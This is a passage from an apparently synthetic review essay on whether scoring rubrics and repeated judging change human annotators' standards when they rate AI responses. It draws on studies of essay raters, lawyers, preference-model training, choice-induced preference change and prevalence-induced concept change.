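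Instructions can also influence people in ways nobody intended. *Don't Blame the Annotator* (Parmar, Mishra and colleagues, 2022) examined datasets of test questions that crowdworkers had written for language models. The workers tended to reproduce patterns from the sample questions in their instructions. This is weaker evidence about how people judge than about what they write, but it suggests that a worked example in a rubric may influence raters as much as the criterion it illustrates.

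Definitions alone do not make annotators apply a standard uniformly. In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues gave 1,095 people in the United States and Germany definitions of five qualities, including toxicity and helpfulness, and asked them to rate chatbot responses for each on a five-point scale. People who rated the same response differed by at least one point in 85.3% of cases. Three people answering at random would differ in 96% of cases, so there was some agreement, but not much. Some of the variation was systematic. For example, men rated responses as 18% less toxic than women did. Although the participants all had the same definition of toxicity, they seem to have applied different thresholds.

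Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025), in *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, offer a way to measure the latitude that a set of principles leaves to annotators, which they call discretion. For each preference pair, they establish which response each principle favours. The principles are in consensus if at least one favours a response and none favours the other. They conflict if two of them favour different responses, and they are indifferent if none favours either. With A and B, a principle of giving practical steps would conflict with a principle of candour, and the annotator's choice would show which she puts first. Where there is consensus she has no such decision to make, and Buyl and colleagues count a choice against it as arbitrary:

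Arbitrariness = consensus pairs in which the annotator chose against the principles / all consensus pairs in which she had a preference

They applied this measure to two public datasets of human choices about safety. Annotators chose against a consensus of the principles 28.9% of the time in Anthropic's dataset and 14.4% of the time in PKU-SafeRLHF.

The annotators had never seen the principles, so those figures don't measure disobedience. Buyl and colleagues took 21 principles from another project and had OpenAI's GPT-4o decide which response each one favoured. Anthropic had largely let its workers use their own intuitions about what was helpful or harmful. Some of the "arbitrary" choices may therefore be mistakes by GPT-4o, and others may rest on considerations missing from the list. PKU-SafeRLHF did specify categories of harm, and its lower figure is consistent with explicit guidance bringing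 choices closer to a written standard, but the two datasets differ in too many other ways to establish that.

*Principles Do Not Apply Themselves* (2026) treats each preference judgment as an act of interpretation, in which the annotator has to work out what a principle means for the case and which principle should prevail when two conflict. A weighted rubric settles those conflicts in advance, but she still has to decide what each criterion means, as Lumley's raters did, and her own standards can influence the score as she interprets it.

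### What the lawyers' rubric scores left out

JudgmentBench, in which lawyers assessed AI-written legal work both with rubrics and by free choice, shows how much a rubric can exclude when experts use it. Yang and colleagues took 30 tasks from a benchmark of realistic legal work, such as revising an indemnification clause or analysing a deposition transcript. They instructed a language model to write answers that were excellent, good or intermediate in six respects, including analytical depth, precision and nuance, so the intended order of quality did not depend on either method of assessment. For each task, a lawyer received one answer at each level and either scored all three with the task's rubric or chose the better answer in each possible pair.

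The rank correlations of 0.908 for choices and 0.150 for rubric scores describe the lawyers' pooled judgments. Their individual judgments were much less reliable. The lawyers chose the intended better answer in 66.9% of pairs and gave it the higher rubric score in 54.2%, counting ties as half. Pooling widens this gap. About 17 lawyers judged each pair of quality levels on each task. If each of 17 people is right 66.9% of the time, independently of the others, a majority of them will be right about 93% of the time. At 54.2%, the majority will be right only about 64% of the time. Choices were also quicker, taking a median of 1.92 minutes, compared with 4.73 for a rubric score.

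Scores on individual criteria hid much of the difference between good and mediocre work. Yang and colleagues compared the points that answers of different quality had earned on the same criterion, and about three-quarters of the comparisons were ties. Total scores varied widely, so the lawyers were not just giving everything high marks, and leaving out the rubrics' penalties made little difference. A criterion that awards a point for identifying a risky clause, for example, gives the same point to an answer that names the clause and to one that also works out its consequences, even if the annotator sees the difference.

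The lawyers' rubric scores recovered the intended order less well than their choices did, which suggests that they were using the rubrics. If they had scored by overall impression and filled in the criteria to match, their totals should have done about as well as their choices. This evidence is not conclusive, because people generally find it easier to compare two things than to put a number on one, and that difficulty would add noise to the scores whatever the rubric contained.

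If the lawyers were partly rewarding length for its own sake, the rubrics may also have kept out some of that bias. The better answers tended to be longer, and much of the lawyers' advantage over chance was associated with that difference. Without that portion, their success rate would fall from 66.9% to roughly 56%, only slightly above the 54.2% for rubric scores. This comparison is rough, because length may have affected the rubric scores too, and thorough legal work often needs more words.

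### When scoring changes the criteria

People who write their own criteria often revise them once they begin to score. *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024), a study of people grading language-model outputs, coined the term "criteria drift" for this. Its participants needed criteria to grade the outputs, but they could only discover those criteria by grading. One participant also gave an output a bad grade without believing it was bad, to be consistent with earlier grades, which suggests that people can comply with a standard they set themselves even when it conflicts with their opinion.

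Later work on scoring tools found similar revisions. Participants in *iRULER* (2026) applied their own rubrics to samples of writing, noticed logical flaws in the rubrics, and sharpened the descriptions of each level. *Who's Keeping Score?* (2026) covers Attune, a system that proposes scoring criteria to its users. One participant noticed that blood loss is more dangerous for children than for adults, and added the patient's age to a list that already included blood loss. Another added criteria for opening hooks and grammatical errors after reading essays in which they seemed to matter. But participants made few such additions and seldom deleted anything, though they were free to reject the criteria, which came largely from the software. Once they had checked the criteria, they used them as a fixed reference for later adjustments in the same exercise.

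Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues (2024), in *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs*, tested for drift more directly. They asked five dietitians, five mathematics teachers and ten lay people to write criteria for answers to three prompts. Everyone then read three AI answers to each prompt and refined or added to their criteria. The experts began with professional knowledge, such as limits on added sugar, and turned to presentation after seeing the answers. The dietitians wrote no criteria about whether an answer was understandable until they had seen the answers, when they wrote an average of 4.2 each.

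Some of the new criteria corrected faults. A dietitian who read an answer recommending the paleo diet and carb cycling added a rule against both. Another wanted answers to call a cereal's sugar content "high" rather than "likely high" once it passed 20% of the recommended daily value. Other criteria were based on features that participants had just seen and liked. After reading an answer that began by saying whether a product was a good choice, one dietitian required answers to do this. Experts, lay people and the language models that did the same exercise became more alike in this respect.

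Szymanski and colleagues ask whether this is real drift or overfitting, meaning that people had tailored their criteria to the few answers they read. They cannot tell which from their experiment. It also had no group that revised its criteria without reading any answers, so some of the additions may have come from having a second chance to think.

Annotators usually cannot revise the rubric they work with. If scoring answers like A and B convinces an annotator that candour deserves points, her own standard moves away from the rubric while her scores still follow it. She might also come to prefer confident, well-organised answers because she reads hundreds of them, much as the dietitians came to require features of the answers they had read. That change would bring her standard closer to the tomato rubric, but it could also happen to someone who read the same answers without ever seeing a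 rubric.

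## Does a rubric's idea of quality outlast the task?

An annotator may apply a rubric faithfully at work and drop its standards afterward. The studies that come closest to testing this used people other than annotators: novice essay raters, players of a simple delivery game, and people who believed that their choices in a bargaining game were training an AI.

### One rubric in two orders

Exam organisations train raters so that an essay gets the same score whoever marks it. Researchers describe the aim as giving every rater the same "mental rubric", meaning the criteria she can keep in mind and how important she considers each one. Ballard (2017), in *The Effects of Primacy on Rater Cognition*, tested whether a rubric's layout could alter this mental rubric. Psychologists have found that people tend to give more weight to what they read first, a pattern known as the primacy effect, so raters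 might give more weight to the criteria a rubric lists first.

Ballard recruited 31 undergraduates who had never scored essays and paid each $150 for about 12 hours' work. The rubric covered content, organisation, vocabulary, language use (chiefly grammar) and mechanics, with 20 points for each. A standard group trained on a version with content in the leftmost column and mechanics in the rightmost, while a reversed group trained on the same text with the columns in the opposite order. Training took about three hours and gave the categories balanced attention. Within two days, each rater scored 20 essays by learners of English. About five weeks later, the raters trained on the other version and scored the same essays again.

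They also filled in a survey eight times, before and after each training session and each scoring session. In it, they rated how important each of the rubric's criteria was when scoring an essay, from 1 (unimportant) to 10 (very important). The first survey came before the raters had seen the rubric. The fifth came at the start of the second round, when they had not used the rubric for five weeks. The average ratings in those two surveys, for the 27 raters in the analysis, were as follows.

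| Category | Standard group, before training | Standard group, five weeks later | Reversed group, before training | Reversed group, five weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Content | 7.7 | 8.1 | 7.3 | 8.4 |
| Organisation | 7.3 | 8.5 | 8.1 | 8.5 |
| Vocabulary | 5.7 | 7.6 | 7.0 | 7.8 |
| Language use | 6.4 | 7.6 | 7.3 | 7.9 |
| Mechanics | 6.5 | 6.9 | 7.5 | 7.7 |

The average for each of the five categories rose in both groups. Right after the first training session, the average across categories had risen by 1.3 points in the standard group and 0.7 in the reversed group, and about four-fifths of that rise remained five weeks later. The gap between the highest and lowest category also narrowed a little in both groups. Raters who had absorbed a rubric with equal points for every category would probably answer this way.

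This is weak evidence that a rubric's idea of quality can outlast the task. Ballard did not test the change from the first survey statistically. Every rater also worked with a rubric, and people who filled in the survey twice without using one might have given higher ratings the second time too. The raters answered the first survey without preparation, but just before the fifth they spent 20 minutes writing out the rubric from memory, which would have brought its criteria to mind.

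### Did the order change what raters believed?

Ballard was mainly interested in the order of the rubric's columns, and she concludes that it affected beliefs. Five weeks after the first round, the standard group, which had first seen mechanics in the last column, rated organisation 1.65 points above mechanics (p = 0.002). In the reversed group, which had first seen mechanics in the first column, the gap was 0.84 points and not statistically significant. Ballard infers that putting mechanics first had raised it to the level of the other categories. Even after training on the reversed version, the standard group rated mechanics about a point below content and organisation, and she takes this as a sign that first impressions persisted.

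But finding a significant gap in one group and a non-significant gap in the other does not show that the two gaps differ. Ballard directly tested whether the groups had different patterns of ratings across the five categories, using the surveys from just before the first scoring session and from five weeks later, and found no significant difference (p = 0.216). The difference in pattern accounted for about 6% of the variation left after setting aside the other effects (partial eta squared = 0.058). Differences between the categories, regardless of group, had a partial eta squared of 0.369.

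The baseline survey weakens the case further. Before anyone had seen the rubric, the standard group already rated content 1.2 points above mechanics, while the reversed group rated it 0.2 below. If order had shaped their beliefs, content's lead should have grown in the standard group and shrunk in the reversed group. Five weeks later, it was still 1.2 in the standard group and had risen to 0.7 in the reversed group, so the groups were further apart before training than after it. With so few raters, chance could produce this pattern or hide a modest effect of order.

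The essay scores do not support the hypothesis either. Ballard compared how severely the two groups scored each category in four overlapping analyses, for a total of 20 comparisons. One was significant at the 5% level, the number expected by chance alone. In that comparison, the standard group scored mechanics more leniently than the reversed group did on the same version of the rubric, but the standard group was scoring for the first time and the reversed group for the second.

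Ballard found no significant change in raters' stated views of what matters over the five weeks between the two surveys she compared (p = 0.692), and any influence of the rubric's layout on those views was too small for her study to detect reliably. Her summary for a foundation that helped fund the work goes beyond these results by presenting the effect of column order on beliefs as an established finding.

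### Remembering a criterion and caring about it

One or two days after the first training session, the raters could reproduce about half of the rubric on a blank copy. Five weeks later, the standard group recalled an average of 35% per category and the reversed group 24%. The order of the columns did affect recall. The standard group, which had seen the content category first, remembered 33% of it, compared with 15% for the reversed group, which had seen it last (p = 0.002).

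So the raters forgot much of the wording, while their importance ratings hardly changed. After five weeks, the standard group remembered mechanics best (55%) but considered it the least important category. Ballard attributes the better recall to concrete, repetitive wording, such as "many", "several" and "no" errors of punctuation. Similarly, an annotator who has used the tomato rubric might remember its 150-word limit long after forgetting the rest, without caring how long an answer is.

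Rating researchers sometimes use "internalise" to mean that a rater knows the criteria by heart, as Ballard does when she discusses her eye-tracking data. Raters occasionally scored mechanics without looking at that column of the rubric. When that column was on the far right, the standard group did so for an average of 2.1 essays out of 20 and the reversed group for 3.6. When it was on the far left, the figures were 0.6 and 2.1. Ballard suggests that the raters may have thought the category unimportant, or may have internalised its descriptions so well that they no longer needed to read them. Even the second explanation falls short of internalisation in Kelman's sense, because raters can memorise descriptions without agreeing with them.

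### What the survey left out

Any change in the raters' importance ratings would still be a change in their beliefs about scoring. The survey asked what was important "when scoring an essay", and Ballard gave it to people who had returned to a university testing project to score more essays. A rater could consider punctuation important in an English placement test but never think about it when reading a friend's story, as Kelman's account of identification would predict.

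The survey also listed only criteria from the rubric, which included neither originality nor humour, so the raters could not report that they had stopped caring about either. Similarly, a survey about the gardener's question that asked only about practical steps, explanation and brevity would miss a loss of interest in candour.

The raters also didn't have to choose between criteria. Someone can give both organisation and mechanics 8 out of 10 and still have changed her mind about which should take priority when they conflict. The survey would also miss application capture, which appears only when someone judges particular cases. Ballard's raters did score real essays, but always with a rubric in front of them, so the study has nothing comparable to an annotator's unprompted choice between A and B.

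Ballard expects longer exposure to a rubric to have a larger effect. Her raters scored 20 essays twice, but professional raters may use one rubric for years, and she predicts that their beliefs about its categories could become deeply entrenched. She bases this partly on older laboratory findings that primacy effects grow stronger over time. The hypothesis is reasonable for people who annotate for weeks, but her experiment was too short to test it.

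### The standards that raters bring with them

One of the most consistent results in Ballard's data counts against the idea that raters simply adopt a rubric's priorities. In every survey from the end of the first training session onwards, both groups rated organisation as the most important category, even though the rubric gave it no more points than the others and listed it second or fourth. Ballard suspects that the students had learned to value organisation in their university writing courses (all had taken at least two), but she allows that they may have picked up the belief while scoring.

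Earlier studies that Ballard reviews fit the first explanation. In 2001, Ling Shi asked native English speakers to score essays without any criteria and give their three main reasons for each score. They mentioned content and organisation before language. Khaled Barkaoui found in 2010 that raters who used a holistic scale, which asks for a single overall score, paid most attention to organisation and to how well the essay communicated as a whole. If raters focus on organisation with no rubric or a loose one, the rubric isn't needed to explain why Ballard's students rated it highly.

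Barkaoui had reached a similar conclusion in a smaller 2007 study. Four raters scored 24 essays with a holistic scale and with one that scored several traits separately. They worked in much the same way with both, and their scores and decisions varied more between raters than between scales. In a 2012 study of eight raters, Cynthia Wiseman likewise identified their backgrounds as a possible reason they applied the same criteria differently. Neither study followed the raters after the task. Still, the findings make it seem less likely that a rubric entirely replaces a rater's standards, because a rater who keeps her own priorities while using a rubric presumably still has them afterwards.

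Experienced raters may hold on to their standards more firmly than novices. Before her experiment began, Ballard asked three experienced raters to try out the rubric. They admitted that they also considered capitalisation and how well an essay answered its prompt, neither of which the rubric mentioned, and these features clearly influenced their scores. Ballard added both to the rubric. Experience had made the raters less dependent on the written criteria, but not necessarily on rubrics in general, since they might have learned to look for capital letters from an earlier scoring scale.

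How often an experienced rater consults a rubric is therefore weak evidence of what she thinks of it. She might rarely look at it because she disagrees with it, because she has adopted its criteria, or because she remembers it well. These possibilities lead to different scores only where the rubric departs from her standards, as it does with A and B. Ballard chose novices because she wanted near-blank slates, and she cautions that experienced raters may respond differently. Her results are more relevant to new crowdworkers than to the lawyers and financial professionals who wrote PRBench's rubrics.

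### Teaching people to judge by a formula

Ballard's raters had to interpret a rubric's phrases, so it is hard to say exactly how a rater who had fully absorbed the rubric would score. A mathematical formula is more precise. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) trained people to judge by one of two formulas, then tested how closely their choices matched that formula.

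An algorithm that learns from human preferences has to assume some rule by which people form them. If people use a different rule, the algorithm draws the wrong conclusions about what they want. Other researchers have addressed this problem by looking for rules that describe people better, while Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried to get people to follow the rule the algorithm assumes.

Their participants learned to play a game in which a vehicle makes deliveries on a grid. In a simple version, each move costs 1 point, each coin earns 1, and reaching the destination earns 50 and ends the game. The participants then looked at pairs of short paths that began at the same place and said which they preferred. The two formulas were:

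Partial return = points collected along the path

Regret = best score possible from the start − (points collected along the path + best score still possible from its end)

Partial return counts only the score earned along the path. Regret measures how far the path fell short of the best play, so it also depends on where the vehicle ended up. Suppose the destination is six moves away, so the best possible score is 50 − 6 = 44. One path takes a three-move detour, collects two coins and ends seven moves from the destination. Another goes three moves straight towards the destination and collects nothing.

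| | Detour with coins | Direct path |
|---|---|---|
| Partial return | 2 − 3 = −1 | 0 − 3 = −3 |
| Best score still possible | 50 − 7 = 43 | 50 − 3 = 47 |
| Regret | 44 − (−1 + 43) = 2 | 44 − (−3 + 47) = 0 |

A person who judges by partial return prefers the detour, and one who judges by regret prefers the direct path. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues convert these numbers into probabilities with the same type of equation that reward models use. With these points, the first person has an 88% chance of choosing the detour and the second has a 12% chance.

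In the first experiment, the researchers showed 39 people each path's partial return, 43 people its regret, and a control group of 42 only the paths. They did not tell anyone to use the numbers, but both groups who saw a number made choices that fitted the corresponding formula better than the control group's did (p < 0.01). Putting a score next to an option was enough to influence people's judgment of it, at least while they could see the score.

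The next experiment removed the numbers. The researchers taught ten people to calculate partial return and ten to calculate regret, gave them practice with feedback, and asked them to judge 50 pairs of paths. Ten more received no training in either formula. Both kinds of training brought people's choices closer to the formula they had learned (p < 0.01). The researchers also reworded the question to suit each formula, so the groups differed in more than their training. In a separate experiment with nine people per group, rewording alone had a small effect. Asking which path had "better immediate outcomes" moved choices significantly towards partial return, but asking which reflected "better decision-making" did not move them significantly towards regret.

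### A new world with new rewards

A follow-up experiment tested more directly whether what people learn in one task carries over to another. Participants learned one of the formulas in the delivery game and then made choices in another grid world, with different rewards, where a spaceship tries to reach Earth. Each group again had ten people. Those who had learned partial return followed it in the new world significantly more closely than the control group did (p < 0.01), but those who had learned regret followed it no more closely than people who hadn't learned it.

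Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that the harder formula tired people out. To calculate regret, participants have to estimate the best possible play from two positions in a world they have only just encountered. Those who had learned regret reported more trouble concentrating and following the formula than those who had learned partial return. Regret training also had less room to bring people's judgments closer to regret. Untrained people's judgments already matched regret more closely than the partial-return group's judgments matched partial return after training, presumably because people naturally care about where a path leads.

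If the result generalises, simple criteria will carry over from one task to another more easily than subtle ones. An annotator can count steps in any answer on any subject, but a criterion such as "suits the reader's level of knowledge" requires a new judgment each time. The parts of a rubric she is most likely to keep using might therefore be the crudest. However, groups of ten are too small to support much confidence in this, and the two formulas differed in how natural they were as well as how simple.

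The transfer also differs from carry-over because the participants seem to have understood that they were supposed to use what they had learned. The follow-up used the procedure of the earlier training experiment, in which the question was worded to suit the formula and participants reported how well they had managed to follow it. They were complying in a new setting, like an annotator who applies one project's rubric to another at the client's request. The experiment had no later session in which they could choose as they liked.

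The training was also not meant to change anyone's values. The paper states that "our approach does not seek to alter the human's unobserved reward function", its term for what a person actually wants. In the experiments, the researchers supplied even this reward function by telling participants how many points everything was worth. The training changed how participants used those points to make a choice. Application capture has the same structure, except that captured people continue to judge by the metric without being told to. The study shows that people can learn such a way of judging in a short time, but not whether they would keep it.

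### A change that survived the end of training

The best evidence of persistence comes from experiments that had no rubric. Treiman, Ho and Kool (2024), in *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making*, used the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum of money and the other accepts or rejects the proposal. If the second player rejects it, neither gets anything, so rejecting an unfair offer costs her money. The researchers told some participants, but not others, that their responses would train an AI to make proposals.

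Across five experiments, people who thought they were training an AI changed their choices to teach it to be fair. Each experiment had roughly 200 to 300 participants, with sums between $1 and $6 at stake, according to *Humans change their own behavior when training AI*, an account from the researchers' university, WashU. The effect appeared whether or not participants stood to benefit from a fairer AI. *Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2023) reports an earlier pair of experiments by the same team that agrees with this result. In the second, people were willing to train an AI they would never encounter.

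The researchers then gave participants in the 2024 study a chance to play again and told them that this time their choices would not train anything. Those who had earlier trained an AI kept playing the same way. The first session had lasted only about five minutes, and the second took place two or three days later, Government Technology reported. Treiman and colleagues conclude that the new behaviour had become habitual.

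This change in judgment began with a training task and continued after the reason for it had gone, so it resembles what is called carry-over in annotators. If five minutes of training an AI can influence a person's choices days later, even a short pilot session could distort a baseline measurement of an annotator's own standards.

The comparison with rubrics has limits. The participants returned to the same game, and the familiar screen may have prompted them to repeat their earlier choices. An annotator who has stopped working would need a similar cue, although she might get one whenever she asks a chatbot a question of her own. The game also involves only one quality, fairness, and has an obvious benchmark for it, an even split. Treiman told Government Technology that fairness is not so clearly defined in many other situations.

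More importantly, nobody gave these participants a standard. They decided for themselves that the AI should be fair, and they may have valued fairness just as much before they came. In the WashU account, Wouter Kool, one of the researchers, noted that the team had not asked people about their motives and said the experiment might simply have brought out a natural tendency to reject unfair offers. If so, training the AI led people to act on a value they already had, whereas an annotator following a rubric that rewards A over B has to act against one.

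People may also be able to learn a standard of fairness from someone else. *Advantageous and disadvantageous inequality aversion can be taught* describes an experiment that recorded participants' own responses to unfair offers before and after they learned another person's preferences. This is closer to using a rubric, which also represents someone else's view of what is acceptable, though learning how another person feels about an unfair offer is more personal than reading a list of criteria.

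How much the persistence reveals about values depends on why people changed their choices. *Do People Think Fast or Slow When Training AI?* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2025) addresses that question with three more experiments on whether people deliberate when they train an AI or respond intuitively, guided by social norms. If the persistence is a habit that people drop as soon as someone questions it, it would be carry-over rather than a change in values.

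## Can the act of judging change what people like?

The people who thought they were training an AI changed their behaviour without any rubric, so some of the effect on annotators may come from judging itself. Annotators explain their verdicts, choose between similar responses, sort responses into categories and receive corrections. Psychologists have studied how each of these activities affects people, though mostly by having participants judge things like jam, posters, coloured dots and faces.

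### Giving reasons

People often can't say exactly why they like something. When asked, they name reasons that come to mind easily and sound plausible, and they may then adopt the opinion those reasons support. Wilson and Schooler (1991), in *Thinking too much*, compared 49 college students' preferences among strawberry jams with experts' ratings. Students who analysed why they liked or disliked the jams agreed less with the experts than students who did not. In a second study, 243 students considered which college courses to take. Some analysed their reasons and others evaluated every attribute of every course. Both groups made choices that matched expert opinion less well than a control group's did.

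Evaluating every attribute is close to what a rubric requires. Wilson and Schooler suggest that evaluating options this way makes them look more alike, whereas analysing the reasons for a preference draws attention to the wrong criteria. The lawyers in JudgmentBench also distinguished less between good and mediocre work when they scored it criterion by criterion.

Disagreeing with experts about jam is not necessarily a mistake, so Wilson, Lisle and colleagues, in *Introspecting About Reasons Can Reduce Post-Choice Satisfaction* (1993), measured whether people were happy with their own choices. They showed 43 female students five posters, two of paintings by Monet and Van Gogh and three humorous ones, such as a cat on a rope with the caption "Gimme a Break". About half of the students wrote down why they liked or disliked each poster, while the rest wrote about their studies and career plans.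 Everyone then rated the posters and, unobserved, picked one to take home. Of those who had given reasons, 64% took a painting, compared with 95% of the others. When a researcher phoned them an average of 25 days later, those who had given reasons were less satisfied with their posters (p = 0.02).

The students found about twice as many reasons for liking the humorous posters as for disliking them, although the control group clearly preferred the paintings. Their ratings then closely followed their reasons, with an average correlation of 0.93. Wilson and colleagues infer that the appeal of the paintings was harder to put into words. A rubric is similarly biased against qualities that are hard to describe, so persuasive force is more likely to be undervalued than candour, which an annotator can easily name once she notices it in response B.

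The students, however, came up with their own reasons, so they had grounds to see them as their own opinions. An annotator who writes that A has four useful steps can regard this as the client's reason. She also has less at stake, because she won't have to live with her choice.

The change in taste may not last either. Wilson and colleagues think that the students' usual way of judging posters returned over the following weeks and left them regretting their choices. This is an inference, because the students were not asked to rate all five posters again, but it fits earlier findings that opinions formed by analysing reasons are poor predictors of later behaviour. For annotators, the equivalent would be carry-over that fades. Constant practice might sustain the carry-over for as long as the job lasts, but may not strengthen it. In another study that Wilson and colleagues cite, people who analysed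 their reasons four times changed their attitudes about as much as people who did so once.

People who know more about a subject seem to be less affected by giving reasons. Among students who had taken few art courses, those who gave reasons rated the paintings 5.56 out of 9 on average, compared with 7.39 in the control group. Among students who had taken more, those who gave reasons averaged 6.50 and the control group 6.25. The difference between the two levels of knowledge was only marginally significant (p = 0.10), but an earlier study of political attitudes found the same pattern. A new annotator may therefore be more susceptible than an expert in the subject. Much of the supporting evidence that Wilson and colleagues cite comes from Wilson's own group, and the poster experiment was small.

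### Choosing between similar options

The idea that people come to like what they have chosen goes back to a 1956 experiment by the psychologist Jack Brehm. In the standard procedure, the free-choice paradigm, participants rate or rank a set of items, choose between two they valued about equally, and then rate or rank them all again. The chosen item tends to rise and the rejected one to fall, a change researchers call spread. The usual explanation is cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding inconsistent thoughts. Choosing one item means giving up whatever was good about the other, and people ease the discomfort by revising their opinions. An annotator who repeatedly chooses between close alternatives would have many occasions to revise their opinions this way.

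In *How Choice Affects and Reflects Preferences* (2010), Chen and Risen pointed out that spread, in which people rank a chosen item higher and a rejected item lower after choosing, can appear even if nobody's preferences change. Rankings measure preferences imperfectly. Suppose a woman ranks one art print 7th and another 9th, then chooses the 9th. Her choice suggests that the first ranking understated how much she liked it, so she will probably rank it higher next time even if choosing had no effect on her. Comparing choosers with a control group does not solve the problem, because researchers usually excluded the choosers who picked the lower-ranked item, about a quarter of them, but could not identify the equivalent people in the control group.

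Chen and Risen tested this with 80 students who ranked 15 prints twice. Half chose between their 7th and 9th prints before the second ranking, and half chose afterwards. A choice made afterwards cannot have influenced the ranking, yet in that group the chosen print still rose by an average of 1.75 places relative to the rejected one, compared with 2.20 in the group that chose first. Most of the apparent effect of choosing was therefore an artefact. The 0.45-place difference between the groups was not statistically significant, but with 40 people per group its 95% confidence interval runs from roughly −0.9 to 1.8 places, so a moderate real effect remained possible.

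In *Choice-induced preference change and the free-choice paradigm*, Alós-Ferrer and Shi later showed that Chen and Risen's mathematical proof was incorrect as stated, though it holds in a particular case. By then other researchers had begun using designs that avoid the artefact. In *Choice changes preferences, not merely reflects them*, Enisman, Shpitzer and Kleiman (2021) combined 43 such studies with 2,191 participants. They found an average effect of 0.40 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.32 to 0.49) and no evidence that publication bias explained it. However, *Do Choices Affect Preferences?* describes an experiment in which participants compared the items directly, and it found no change. On balance, choosing seems to alter preferences somewhat.

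Choosing an option seems to make people like it more only when they choose freely, and an annotator who picks A because it earns more points has not chosen freely. In an experiment described in PsyPost's *Our preferences change to reflect the choices we make, even three years later*, participants rated holiday destinations, chose between similar ones, and rated them again immediately and three years later. Both times, they liked the destinations they had chosen more than before, but their ratings showed no such change for destinations a computer had instructed them to choose.

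Alós-Ferrer and Granic (2021), in *Does choice change preferences?*, studied choices with an obvious answer. Each participant first chose between a target lottery and another that was plainly better or plainly worse. The researchers decided which at random, so they controlled whether the participant would choose or reject the target. The participant then chose between the target and a third lottery that was neither plainly better nor plainly worse. Each person made eight choices of each kind, for real money. Having chosen the targets rather than rejected them made no detectable difference to the later choices. Among the 586 people in the main analysis, those who had chosen the targets picked them 6.05 times out of eight in the second stage, compared with 6.02 times for those who had rejected them.

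The tomato rubric settles the choice between A and B just as plainly, by 9 points to 5. Unlike the lottery players, an annotator who prefers B has to act against her own opinion, and this conflict could create dissonance. But she can easily explain choosing A, because the client is paying her to follow the rubric. This route therefore seems more likely to affect annotators who give free overall preferences than those who apply strict criteria.

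Even then, the experiments show people coming to like particular items more. An annotator who comes to like response A slightly more may not come to like numbered steps in general, and she may never see A again. Alós-Ferrer and Granic mention a broader effect that could matter more here. People tend to develop a liking for things merely because they have encountered them, and researchers have replicated this finding in many settings. An annotator who reads hundreds of confident, well-organised answers could come to prefer them in this way, whatever she chooses.

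### Sorting when cases become rare

Many rubric items are yes-or-no questions, and an annotator may answer the same one hundreds of times. Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018), in *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, studied how people's categories change over such repeated judgments. In their first experiment, 21 students saw 1,000 dots, one at a time, ranging from very purple to very blue, and said whether each was blue. After 200 dots, the researchers began reducing the share of blue dots for some students, from 50% to an eventual 6%. These students started to call dots blue that they had earlier called not blue.

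In further experiments, the category of blue widened even when the researchers warned students that blue dots would become rarer, asked them to be consistent, or offered $10 to the five most consistent. When blue dots became more common instead, the category narrowed. The effect also appeared in more complex judgments. As threatening faces became rare, students began to see neutral faces as threatening. As plainly unethical research proposals became rare, participants rejected more of the ambiguous ones.

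Suppose a rubric deducts points for overconfident advice. As the developer improves the model, blatant cases become less common, and the annotator may start penalising milder ones like A, though nobody has reworded the criterion. Like annotators, participants in the dot study made many judgments about a category somebody else had named and had little personal stake in the answers. Unlike chatbot responses, though, the dots varied in only one way.

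Feedback can reverse the effect. Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021) cut the share of blue dots from 50% to 10% in a preregistered experiment with 51 people in the analysis (*Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions*). Without feedback, people called more of the ambiguous dots blue, as before. When told after each answer whether it was right, they called fewer of them blue. Lyu and colleagues suggest that people without feedback notice how often they are saying no and compensate, while people with feedback notice when they wrongly call a dot blue. An annotator who gets no feedback might therefore come to see overconfidence in more responses, and one whom the client corrects after every item might come to see it in fewer.

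People who received corrective feedback first also tended to keep their stricter standard after the feedback stopped, at least for the rest of the experiment. In a second experiment, which used rounded and bumpy shapes, the category did not widen at all in the later trials without feedback.

Dolan (2022), in *New research suggests a basic cognitive mechanism underlies the normalization of thin female bodies*, reports a similar shift, in which seeing a disproportionate number of thin bodies changed what women considered a normal weight. Albrecht and Spektor, in *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change*, note that the effect seems to occur in judgments of women's bodies but not men's. They describe a leading explanation, range–frequency theory, in which people judge each item by its place among the others they have recently seen. It is unclear whether the category stays changed after the unusual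 mix ends. If the change is temporary, an annotator's idea of overconfidence should return to normal once she goes back to reading ordinary advice.

The mix of items may affect more than the labels people use. *The effect of stimulus frequency and range on category differentiation*, a 2025 conference abstract, describes a task in which people rated how similar colours were without categorising them. Their ratings also depended on which colours were common.

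The effect is therefore only partly about rubrics. The mix of responses causes it, while the rubric directs the annotator's attention to a particular category. The change doesn't necessarily bring her closer to what the rubric's author meant or alter what she likes. Just as students who called more dots blue had not come to like blue more, an annotator might find overconfidence in more responses while disliking it exactly as much as before.

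### Learning from a biased judge

Annotators often learn how their verdicts compare with someone else's, such as a reviewer's or an automatic score. Glickman and Sharot (2024), in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, studied what happens when the other judge is biased. They showed 50 people arrays of 12 faces for half a second each and asked whether the faces were more sad or more happy on average. Half of the arrays were more sad, but people answered "more sad" 53% of the time. An image classifier trained on these answers exaggerated the bias, classifying 65% of new arrays as more sad.

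New participants then worked with this AI for 300 trials, in each of which they gave their own answer, saw the AI's, and could change theirs. Before working with the AI, they answered "more sad" 49.9% of the time. While working with it, they gave that as their first answer 56.3% of the time overall and 61.4% of the time in the last block of trials. They gave these first answers before seeing the AI's answer for the same array, so they had learned to judge more like the AI rather than simply deferring to it.

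People who worked with human partners showed no such increase. Those partners were less biased than the AI, so there was less bias to learn. Participants also absorbed less of the AI's bias when the researchers told them it was a person. Glickman and Sharot add that AI judgments are usually less noisy than human ones, which makes their patterns easier to learn. A reviewer who applies a rubric strictly may be similarly consistent, giving an annotator who marks B as better the same correction every time.

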